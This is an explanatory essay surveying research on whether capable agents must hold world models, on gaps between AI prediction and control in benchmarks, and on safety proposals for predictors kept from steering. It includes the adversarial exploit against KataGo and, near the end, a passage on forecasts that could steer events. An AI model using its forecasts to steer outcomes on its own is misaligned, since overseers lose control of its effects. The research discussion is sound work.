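The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes several steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on which is more likely to work.

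The theorem allows for imperfect agents. An agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent meets this standard on every goal up to a certain depth, though the proof uses only a small set of those goals.

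The goals in that set are either-or choices. Suppose a robot can pull at a sticky drawer, which opens with probability 0.3. The researchers could ask it to do one of two things:

- press the left button, then pull the drawer ten times and have it open at most *k* times
- press the right button, then pull the drawer ten times and have it open more than *k* times

The buttons serve only to commit the robot to one option. If *k* is 2, the right-hand option is better, with a 62% chance of success. If *k* is 3, the left-hand option is better, with a 65% chance. A competent robot therefore changes buttons when *k* goes from 2 to 3, and an observer who sees the change can infer that the drawer opens about three times in ten, even though the robot never states this probability. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state, the observer can recover a complete world model.

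A less competent robot may change buttons too early or too late, but the observer's error has a limit:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability and *n* is the depth of the goals. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51, which corresponds to 25 pulls of the drawer, and 0.06 at depth 201, which corresponds to 100. Depth can make up for a lot of incompetence. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one still reveals the probability to within 0.11 if it keeps up that standard to depth 401.

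Rare events are an exception. If pulling the drawer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off an alarm, the permitted error for an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 would be about 0.0035 at depth 201. That is more than three times the alarm's probability, so a very capable agent could act as though the alarm would never go off.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked because they did well on average.

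This experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the agents chose their actions using explicit world models. It shows that an observer can recover a world model from the choices of an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether model-free agents acquire one.

### Why planning ahead makes the difference

An agent that cares only about the next step, however, can choose optimally without knowing how likely each outcome is. Suppose it has one chance to open a door and can press either of two buttons. It only needs to know which button is more likely to work, so it will make the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 60% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that for purely short-sighted goals, even an optimal agent's choices do not constrain the value of any particular probability. They do this by considering environments where all the actions available in a state have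 the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever those effects are.

Ranking actions is no longer enough when a goal has several stages. Suppose an agent can take two routes to a treasure, each with two locked doors. On the first route, the doors open with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. On the second, each door opens with probability 0.7. An agent that looks only at the first door prefers the first route, but the second is better, with a 49% chance of success compared with 45%. To choose well among many such routes, the agent needs to know how likely each step is to work.

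The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains this information. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan. It also doesn't show that the agent could report it. Many cyclists begin a left turn by steering slightly to the right, but would describe the turn incorrectly if asked. An AI agent could likewise make choices that reflect accurate forecasts but give poor forecasts when asked. If prediction requires stating probabilities, such an agent would be a strong controller and a weak predictor. A tester who relied on its stated forecasts would underestimate what it had learned.

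### Random behaviour, hidden states and changing worlds

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Randomness in the agent's actions makes the recovered model less accurate. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.2, the maximum error at depth 201 rises from about 0.06 to 0.09.

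For agents that act at random, the proof also requires a failure rate below one half. The probabilities of the two options in each goal add up to one, so an agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin will succeed half the time. It therefore always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, even though its choices carry no information.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't act at random. For example, a robot could choose between having the drawer open on one pull and having it stay shut on three pulls in a row. If an optimal robot prefers the single opening, the drawer must open with probability at least about 0.32. Repeating the choice with different numbers of pulls narrows the range. An agent therefore needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

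The result for hidden states is stranger, because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. The result holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent can wander at random until it has reached the drawer as many times as it needs to, so only the choice of button takes any knowledge. It may achieve the goal without realising. Cifuentes accepts that the theorem can fail for goals that refer only to what the agent observes, since an agent that always sees the same thing doesn't need to know anything about the hidden states. The theorem might also fail if speed mattered, as it does in most real tasks.

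Agents may also have to cope with changes in the environment itself. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of what influences what. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

Adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than pursuing a new goal in a familiar one. A sailor who sees that the air pressure and a barometer's needle always change together can plan a voyage without knowing which moves the other. But if someone jams the needle, only a sailor who knows that the pressure moves it will understand that it has become useless.

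### Whether the tests are already predictions

The drawer goals look like bets. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explicitly treats them as bets and builds a broader theory on that idea. The theory covers agents that act at random or see only part of their environment, and it requires only that they do well on average across a set of test tasks.

When the agent sees only part of its environment, each test task specifies a series of actions and a possible result. The agent reports whether it expects the result, the actions take place, and the agent succeeds if its report was correct. If the result has an 80% chance of occurring, an agent that always says yes succeeds 80% of the time, and one that says no one time in ten succeeds 74% of the time, a relative shortfall of 7.5%. A low average shortfall therefore means that the agent rarely gives the less likely answer, except when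 the two answers are almost equally likely to be correct.

These tasks are effectively predictions. The agent doesn't choose the actions, and its report has no effect on what happens, so a weather forecaster with no means of acting could get a perfect score. For these tasks, the theorem shows only that an agent good at predicting must be able to predict, which is weak evidence that control requires prediction. Nayebi acknowledges this limitation, calling them "action-conditioned prediction tasks" and noting that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

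The objection also applies to Richens and colleagues, although their agent has to carry out the option it chooses. This difference is small in Cifuentes's proof, because wandering at random is good enough to carry out either option, so all the agent's reasoning is in its first move.

A defender can reply that real tasks involve many such bets. The maintenance robot has to judge whether it is more likely to succeed by repairing the machine or by finding an engineer, and a doctor has to judge which of two treatments is more likely to work. An agent that makes such choices well in enough different circumstances reveals a lot about the probabilities involved. This seems right, but the conclusion then depends on how closely matched the alternatives are. If one treatment is always far better than the other, a doctor can do very well without knowing how likely either is to work.

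Nayebi proves a version of this point. Simple yes-or-no bets may reveal only whether an event is more likely than not, so an agent can place them perfectly without distinguishing a 60% chance from a 90% one. To find out what probability the agent assigns to the event, a tester has to offer it a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. If the agent prefers betting on the event to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, but not to one with an 80% chance, it must put the event's probability between 70% and 80%.

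The paper's result about memory is more convincing as a claim about control. If two patients look identical but one has already had the maximum dose of a drug, a nurse who has forgotten which is which has to treat them alike, and so will make a mistake with at least one of them. In general, to act well or bet well, an agent must remember any difference in the past that reverses the right choice.

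These tests also don't require an agent to know what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. Even an agent that knows exactly how likely each action is to have each effect may be unable to work this out. Nayebi shows that doing so generally takes further assumptions about how chance affects the different actions.

### Controllers that do without prediction

The theorems allow for controllers that contain very little information about their environment. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming in a straight line while the concentration of nutrients is rising and turning in a random direction more often when it is not. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, a researcher, said that biologists describe the bacterium as keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, but that their actual models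 of it are simple dynamical ones. The bacterium only has to compare the present with the recent past. This works because nutrients usually spread out smoothly, but the bacterium could not plan to leave a small supply of food to reach a bigger one.

Natural selection is a more difficult case because it has produced structures as complex as eyes, wings and immune systems without any foresight. It fits Brooks's slogan well, since organisms vary and the world itself tests the variants. The theorems don't apply to it because nobody can give it a new goal, and because it acts only on a change's present effects. A change that reduces an organism's chances of reproducing now will tend to disappear, even if it would have been useful later. In giraffes, for example, a nerve that connects the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up again. Evolution could only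 lengthen the existing route, although an engineer would have chosen a shorter one.

Natural selection can work without foresight because it can fail an enormous number of times. A new antibiotic may kill nearly all the bacteria in a population, but a few resistant mutants can replace them. An individual animal can't learn about predators this way. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal would need a world model if it had to get either-or tasks right without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure could kill it. Natural selection may therefore have produced brains that predict a great deal, even though it makes no predictions itself.

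Go programs seem at first to be another counterexample. KataGo was far stronger than any human player when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers trained programs to look for its weaknesses. In work published in 2022 and 2023, one of these programs won more than 90% of its games against KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually failed to detect the danger until it was too late. The attacking program otherwise played poorly, and amateurs could beat it. A skilled human player learned the same trick and beat KataGo with it.

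KataGo chooses its moves partly by predicting who will win from each position, and these predictions were badly wrong about the ring. It was a strong controller and a good predictor in ordinary positions, but weak at both in these unusual ones. This is evidence that prediction and control are linked, although it also shows that a long record of success is a poor guide to situations the record doesn't cover. The attacking program is a better example of control with little general understanding, since it was extremely effective against one opponent but had learned little else about the game.

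A controller can do without much prediction if it has a narrow task, looks only one step ahead, has an actuator strong enough to work in any circumstances, or can keep trying after it fails. Such a controller can still do harm. The Slammer worm of January 2003, a 376-byte program, sent copies of itself to random internet addresses. It infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, without a model of the network or of the people trying to stop it. But it could do only one thing, and administrators could stop it by blocking the port it used. An agent that had to find another way in, and then pursue any new goal it was given, would need to know a good deal about how its surroundings would respond, especially if it had limited means and few chances to try again.

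## Can a strong predictor be a weak controller?

An agent that pursues many goals with limited means has to be good at prediction. But a good predictor isn't necessarily good at achieving goals, because it still has to choose actions, and it can choose badly for several reasons even when its forecasts are accurate.

### Knowing the rules of Go

Given a position and a move, a short program that contains the rules of Go can perfectly predict the next position, including which stones are captured. It always assigns probability 1 to what happens, so it gets the best possible log score. But it doesn't help decide where to play, and a person who has only just learned the rules is a terrible player.

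To choose well, a player has to plan, which means working out where each move would lead and comparing the results. Go has far too many possible games to do this exhaustively. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, so there are nearly 4 billion ways to play the next four moves, and a game can last more than 200. Tic-tac-toe has only 255,168 possible games, so a computer can check them all and turn the rules into perfect play. The rules of Go also contain all the information needed for perfect play, but working it out would take too much computation.

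A defender of the prediction view could reply that the program answers only easy questions. If a predictor could tell who would win after each possible move, assuming the best play by both sides, anyone could play perfectly by picking the move with the best forecast. KataGo works partly in this way. That much is right, but skill at forecasting the next position isn't enough to forecast the winner. Somebody or something must also do the planning, either during training or when the question is asked.

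Language models have had trouble even with tic-tac-toe. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a text version of the game in which leading models of the time had barely beaten an opponent that moved at random. They trained the smallest version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, by reinforcement learning. Its average result against the random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game. Against a strong program that searches ahead, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing. Good results depended on listing the legal moves in the prompt, so some of the model's trouble was probably with following the board rather than planning.

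### Small errors in the wrong place

Many agents learn a world model and then plan with it. Engineers usually train the model to predict the next step as accurately as possible, but judge the agent by how well it does its task. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this conflict in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, better prediction of the next step did not always come with better control. A model's overall accuracy doesn't determine whether it is accurate enough where the task needs it.

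Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 kinds of movement equally often, five of them at the top of a staircase. One world model mispredicts each kind of movement 2% of the time. Another is always right on the level floor, but at the staircase it always predicts that the floor continues. The second model's average error is only 0.5%, but a robot that relies on it will fall down the stairs.

Planning can make such errors more harmful. A planner picks the plan that scores highest under its model, and a plan may score highly because the model is wrong about it. For example, a robot may choose a shortcut across a stairwell because its model has floor where the stairs are.

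Errors also build up over a long plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 100 steps of a plan right only about 37% of the time. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists compounding errors among the causes of the mismatch. According to the paper, the mismatch is often acceptable for an agent with a single task, because the model only has to be accurate in the situations that task produces. It becomes critical when the environment changes and the agent meets situations its model has never covered.

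Lambert and colleagues' first remedy was to give some observations more weight than others when training the model. This works only if someone knows which outcomes matter, as with schemes for weighting the bits of a compressed file. The mismatch between prediction and control is compatible with the close link that studies found between prediction and later performance in chess and coding models, because those studies averaged over many problems. Such averages reveal little about how well a model handles a single important detail, such as the only staircase in a building.

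### Watching an expert and acting alone

A predictor can also go wrong because seeing an action is different from taking it. Suppose one of two doors, chosen at random, hides a prize and the other hides a frog. An expert knows which door hides the prize and always opens it. A predictor watches thousands of these games. It never learns where the prize is before the expert chooses, but it sees which door the expert opens and what is behind it.

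The predictor can't tell which door the expert will open, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened the left door, it can be certain of a prize:

P(prize on left | expert opens left) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

It needs one bit to encode the choice of door and none to encode the result, and no predictor could do better.

Now suppose the predictor has to play the game itself by doing what it predicts the expert would do. It picks a door at random, say the left one. In every game it has seen, an open left door meant that the prize was on the left, so it expects the prize with certainty. The true chance is one half. Its own choice would have been the same wherever the prize was, so the correct calculation is

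P(prize on left | predictor opens left) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives this example with boxes instead of doors. It calls the error a self-delusion because the predictor treats its own action as evidence about the world. The action reveals nothing, unlike an expert's choice, which reveals what the expert knows. To avoid the error, a predictor must treat its own actions as interventions, like the coin toss that decided whether the man took an umbrella, and learn only from their effects.

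More games with the expert would not help, because none of them shows what happens when someone opens a door without knowing where the prize is. The predictor's perfect record covers only games that the expert plays. In its own games, it gives zero probability to a frog that turns up half the time, which is the worst possible log score. (AIXI with a bad prior also predicts well and acts badly, but it never tries the action that would correct it. Here the first frog reveals the mistake.)

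Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer task with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator has all these figures but not the identity of the best lever.

Suppose the imitator pulls lever 3. If it mistakes its own choice for the expert's, it multiplies the odds that lever 3 is the best, relative to any other lever, by six (0.6 ÷ 0.1). If the lever then pays nothing, it cuts those odds to a third (0.25 ÷ 0.75). The odds are still twice what they were before the pull, so the imitator has become more confident in lever 3 after a failure.

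In one run, the imitator chose lever 3 on 19 of 20 pulls, although lever 1 was the best and lever 3 paid out only five times. In a second run it mostly pulled another wrong lever, and in a third it happened to settle on the right one. When it counted only the payouts as evidence, it came to favour the best lever in all three runs. Six runs are too few to test the difference, but they illustrate it, and the arithmetic shows why the first method goes wrong.

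Language models can make the same mistake. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine asking a model who wrote a certain research paper. The model guesses "Maxwell" with low confidence. People who name an author usually have some reason to, so a model trained on human text may treat its own guess as evidence and repeat it with more confidence.

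How much this matters depends on what information the expert has that the predictor lacks. If the predictor were given the prize's location, it could copy the expert without error. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the available observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

### Training on the predictor's own actions

One remedy is to bring the expert back, using what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The predictor takes its own action, and the expert then shows what the right action would have been. Training rewards the predictor for the probability it gave to the expert's action, but the predictor's own action stays in the history it continues from. The predictor therefore learns what to do after its own choices, which reveal nothing about what the expert knows.

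However, the expert has to be available throughout, and recordings can't replace them. If the predictor opens the left door in a game where the recorded expert opened the right one, the recording can't show what would have followed. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that requires no expert. They recorded simulated experts opening a padlock with 15 switches, flipping one at a time. The correct settings for the first ten switches were always the same, but those for the last five changed from game to game. The experts knew the full code. A small model trained to predict their moves could learn the first ten settings but not the last five. Because every flip of the last five switches in the recordings was correct, the model treated its own guesses as correct when it played alone and predicted that the lock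 would open.

The researchers then trained the model further on its own attempts, labelled by whether they had worked. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's probability that the lock was open with the truth, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where zero would mean no error. But the model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training had made the model's probability more accurate while giving it little more control. A good player who didn't know the last five settings would work through all 32 possibilities, which takes planning as well as an accurate estimate of what one knows.

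The recordings were still valuable. A model that learned only from random play opened the padlock in 0.05% of its games.

Douglas and colleagues also describe an error that arises even when the predictor has complete information. In their example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses. The best opening is a diamond, if the player then chooses two more.

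Suppose a predictor learns from people who play at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart. When asked to play like a winner, the predictor starts with a heart two thirds of the time, and wins two thirds of its games overall. Its forecasts about the random players are perfect, but they don't account for the fact that the predictor itself would always choose two more diamonds after an opening diamond. It therefore chooses its first move as though someone less competent will make the rest.

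Training the model on its own winning games gradually fixes this. Diamond openings now win every time and heart openings half the time, so each round of training doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The odds start at 1 to 2, rise to even after one round and 2 to 1 after two, and are above 500 to 1 after ten. Douglas and colleagues prove that such repeated training leads to the best possible policy in any finite game with a simple win-or-lose reward, as long as the model initially gives every action some chance.

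They also trained a small model on every possible game of tic-tac-toe and had it imitate winners. Moving first against an opponent that played at random, it scored 0.71 on average, with a win worth 1 and a draw 1/2. After two rounds of training on its own games, it scored 0.83. The model had already seen every possible game, so the new information in those rounds was how the model itself plays.

Making a predictor larger does not remove either error, because even a perfect predictor of the original data would make them. But developers already train chatbots and agents on their own outputs during post-training, which should reduce both. (Douglas and colleagues suggest that a developer might leave the errors in place deliberately to limit what a model can do, which is one of several proposals for keeping a predictor passive.)

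### The knowing-doing gap

A system may draw the right conclusion and still not act on it. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. To measure it, they need a task where they can check the system's conclusion and its action separately.

Schmied and colleagues used bandit tasks, in which a language model had 50 chances to press buttons with unknown average rewards. A standard method is to score each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often, and press the one with the highest score. The researchers asked the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them.

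The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried instead (58% of the time by one figure in the paper, 64% by another).

More generally, the models explored too little. With ten buttons available, the smallest model tried 40% of them and the two larger models tried 65%. The smallest also tended to copy whatever it had done most often, even when this earned little. If someone had pressed the same button many times, it chose that button 96% of the time. In this it resembled the lever-puller that took its own choices as evidence. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from pretraining on text.

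Reinforcement learning partly fixed this. In the smallest model, it raised the share of buttons tried by 12 percentage points. When the history contained few repetitions, it cut the rate of copying from 70% to 35%, but copying remained common after many repetitions. A reward for trying new buttons helped further. Schmied and colleagues trained only the two smaller models this way, so the result does not show how much the same training would have narrowed the gap they measured in the largest.

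Two simpler measures worked at least as well. When the researchers had the largest model try every button once before choosing freely, it performed almost as well as the standard method, so much of its weakness was in gathering information rather than using it. Versions of the smallest model trained to imitate the standard method also did about as well as that method. Imitation could work here because the standard method uses only rewards that the model can see, whereas the experts with the doors and the padlock knew something hidden from the model.

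The gap can cause large losses in longer tasks. Deb and Krishnan (2026) built *STOCKTAKE*, a simulation in which a model runs an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions affect the importer's costs: demand, a supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of a canal. Each week the model sees noisy signs of these conditions, explains in writing what it thinks is happening, and places an order. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

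Deb and Krishnan scored each model between two reference policies. A simple rule that orders up to a fixed target and ignores all the warning signs gets 0. A stronger policy, which gets 1, works in two stages. It first uses the same signs the model sees to calculate the probability of each hidden condition, then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the order that would cost least on average. The score is

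skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of stronger policy).

In one scenario, costs were $9,101 with the simple rule, $6,932 with the stronger policy and $8,539 with Claude Sonnet 5, which gives the model a skill of 0.26.

Four models each played 50 scenarios once. A grader, itself a language model, read their explanations and recorded which problems they had noticed.

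| Model (Deb and Krishnan) | Hidden problems detected | Average delay (weeks) | Skill | Scenarios cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four detected most problems within a week, but the two fastest would have done better on average if they had ignored the signs and followed the simple rule.

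Both models correctly recognised a disruption, but one then ordered too little and the other too much. In one scenario, a port was congested, and Claude Sonnet 5 counted 104 units stuck behind the congestion as supplies on their way. It stopped ordering by sea and ended with four weeks of empty shelves. In another, a canal closed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed its freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra stock and ordered 80 more units, although it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week. The canal reopened after two weeks, but the model kept paying for these measures.

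Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures come from control, not from estimating the hidden conditions. They have strong evidence that detecting a problem isn't enough, but weaker evidence that the models predicted well. The detection score counts a problem as detected if the model mentions it, doesn't penalise false alarms, and doesn't test whether the model correctly predicted how long the problem would last. Ordering too much during a two-week closure could result from a bad forecast of its length as easily as from a bad decision. The stronger policy had an advantage because it had the true probabilities that each problem would begin, continue or end, while the models had only a description in words.

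In scenarios with long disruptions, the models ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which they had correctly identified a problem. This figure needs careful interpretation. Across all scenarios, the models ran out less often in weeks when they missed a problem than in weeks when they identified one, probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to cope with.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a 9-by-9 grid where it had to fetch a key and pass through a locked door. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's position, and whether it had the key, from its internal activity. They also inferred from its moves how much it seemed to value each state. The belief-action gap is the value the model lost by not taking the best move according to those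 estimates.

The gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. Reasoning therefore brought the model's actions closer to its apparent beliefs, but it didn't make those beliefs more accurate. The classifiers found the model's exact position 35% of the time before it reasoned and 13% afterwards.

The model also sometimes chose bad moves while correctly answering direct questions about its state. In 161 cases, it changed its preferred move from a good one to a bad one while reasoning, and in 66 of those, all six of its answers about its current state stayed correct. In three cases, it walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked.

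These measurements are indirect. A classifier can find information in a model that the model never uses, and the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The study also covers only one grid and one model. Its direct evidence, such as the walls, is easier to interpret than the size of the gap.

### Whether the gap lasts

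Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of test scores up to late November 2026, includes newer models from all four companies in *STOCKTAKE*: GPT-6.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A gap between prediction and control that was large in July might be much smaller by December.

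AI systems have become much better at prediction. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares their forecasts of future events with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. An earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the humans ahead by about a year of AI progress and estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems, including entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

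Some of that accuracy may come from copying prediction markets. Part of the test uses questions from these markets, and the AI systems are given the market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of ForecastBench's entrants had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it. *Not So Fast*, a reply from the forecasting company Good Judgment, points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A system that copied the price could predict events accurately without understanding them, and could do little to influence them. This objection doesn't apply to the other half of the test, which uses questions about economic and other data. In early results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on those questions.

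Control lagged well behind prediction at some companies. In the month when xAI's forecasting entries matched superforecasters, its Grok 4.5 did worse than the simple ordering rule in *STOCKTAKE* and scored 0.32% on ARC-AGI-3, a test using unfamiliar games. The comparison is loose, because forecasting entries can combine several models and use search tools, but it suggests that the two abilities could be far apart.

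*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test in which an agent plays games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan and carry out a way to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them completed it on their first attempt.

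The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with a good human player. The foundation squares the ratio, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% for that level. It also stops an agent that has taken five times as many actions as the human, so an agent that finished every level just before the cutoff would score 4%. In March 2026, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

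Those scores came mainly from failures of prediction, rather than from good predictors failing to act. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize studied 160 games played by the two models, which both scored below 0.5%. The most common failure was that a model identified what an action did, such as rotating an object, but didn't infer the rule that made this useful, which is a weakness in its world model. The knowing-doing gap also appeared, since GPT-5.5 was more likely than Opus 4.7 to state the right idea but less likely to turn it into a plan.

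The scores also depended on the test's software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and, in long games, dropped the oldest moves. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model.

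The best models then improved quickly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two set-ups it now uses to test models. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves its reasoning. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2, reached 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's table of results.

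GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels in the set-up that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could solve the games. When GPT-6 Astra could also write code, it built models of the games, programs to plan its moves, and in one case a program to check its predictions against what happened. In these games, it was good at both prediction and control.

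The gap remains large in some other current models. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test, the model sees a few examples of a pattern and has to produce the missing picture, so it must work out a rule but doesn't need to explore. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. Some of these differences may come from how ARC Prize ran the tests, but a model can evidently still be good at finding rules in examples and very poor at discovering them through its own actions.

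Success at ARC-AGI-3 is also weaker evidence about tasks like running an importer. Its games are deterministic, and nothing happens until the agent acts. In *STOCKTAKE*, the signs are unreliable, an order may take a month to arrive, and costs keep rising while the model waits. ARC Prize notes that its games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The best test of whether the knowing-doing gap has closed would be to run the newer models through tasks like *STOCKTAKE* and score their forecasts of how long each problem would last.

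A low control score can reflect the set-up more than the model. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 37 percentage points when ARC Prize preserved its reasoning between moves, and anyone who runs a model can make this kind of change without retraining it.

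## Can a predictor be kept from steering?

A gap between prediction and control is a fault in a system that has to run an import business. Some safety researchers would like to create one deliberately, by building a system that understands the world very well but has no goals of its own. People could then use its forecasts without worrying about what it was trying to achieve. Others doubt that anyone could separate prediction from control in a very capable system.

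Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are among those who doubt that a predictor can be kept from steering. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines intelligence as prediction plus steering, where steering, or goal achievement, means directing events towards a chosen outcome. An online supplement to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains why they treat the two differently. Forecasts are scored against the one outcome that occurs, so good predictors with the same information end up making similar forecasts. Any system good at predicting the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black, never plaid. But equally skilled steerers can pursue opposite outcomes, as two generals on opposite sides of a war might.

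This matters to engineers because more data and computing power tend to correct a predictor's mistakes but not an agent's choice of goal, since no simple score measures whether a goal is good.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI, a system that predicts without steering. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), he compared it to the laws of physics, which predict what will happen but have no preference about it. Bengio thinks a machine could separate its understanding of the world from desires, though humans can't.

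### Whether good prediction requires steering

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that prediction and steering are different in theory, but they object that making superhuman predictions takes work that involves steering. A physicist who needs better data has to design an experiment, build the apparatus, and change the plan if the apparatus needs stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next requires some strategy. Solomonoff's ideal predictor avoids this because it runs every possible program and waits for the data to arrive, but a real system has limited time and has to choose how to use it.

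LawZero says its system won't do experiments. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says that the system should average their forecasts and not try to find out which theory is right. People could still run an experiment and add the result to the data. Ruling out experiments by the system avoids steering but makes its predictions worse, because a system that could look for evidence would often settle the question sooner. The loss may be large for questions about causes. Data from passive observation often can't show which of two things causes the other without further assumptions, although Scientist AI would also learn from experiments that people had already done.

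The argument about thinking is harder to avoid, and LawZero's design does include a component that chooses which ideas to consider. But a system can direct its own thinking without trying to direct events. A chess program decides which lines of play to examine next, and this has no effect on anything outside the computer. The argument therefore doesn't prove that a strong predictor must try to influence the world. A system that learns to pursue goals in its own thinking might still go on to pursue goals in the world, and whether it does probably depends on how people train it.

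### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can also influence the world without experiments, because people read its forecasts. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the probability that a bank will fail. If the estimate is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If it is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 98%.

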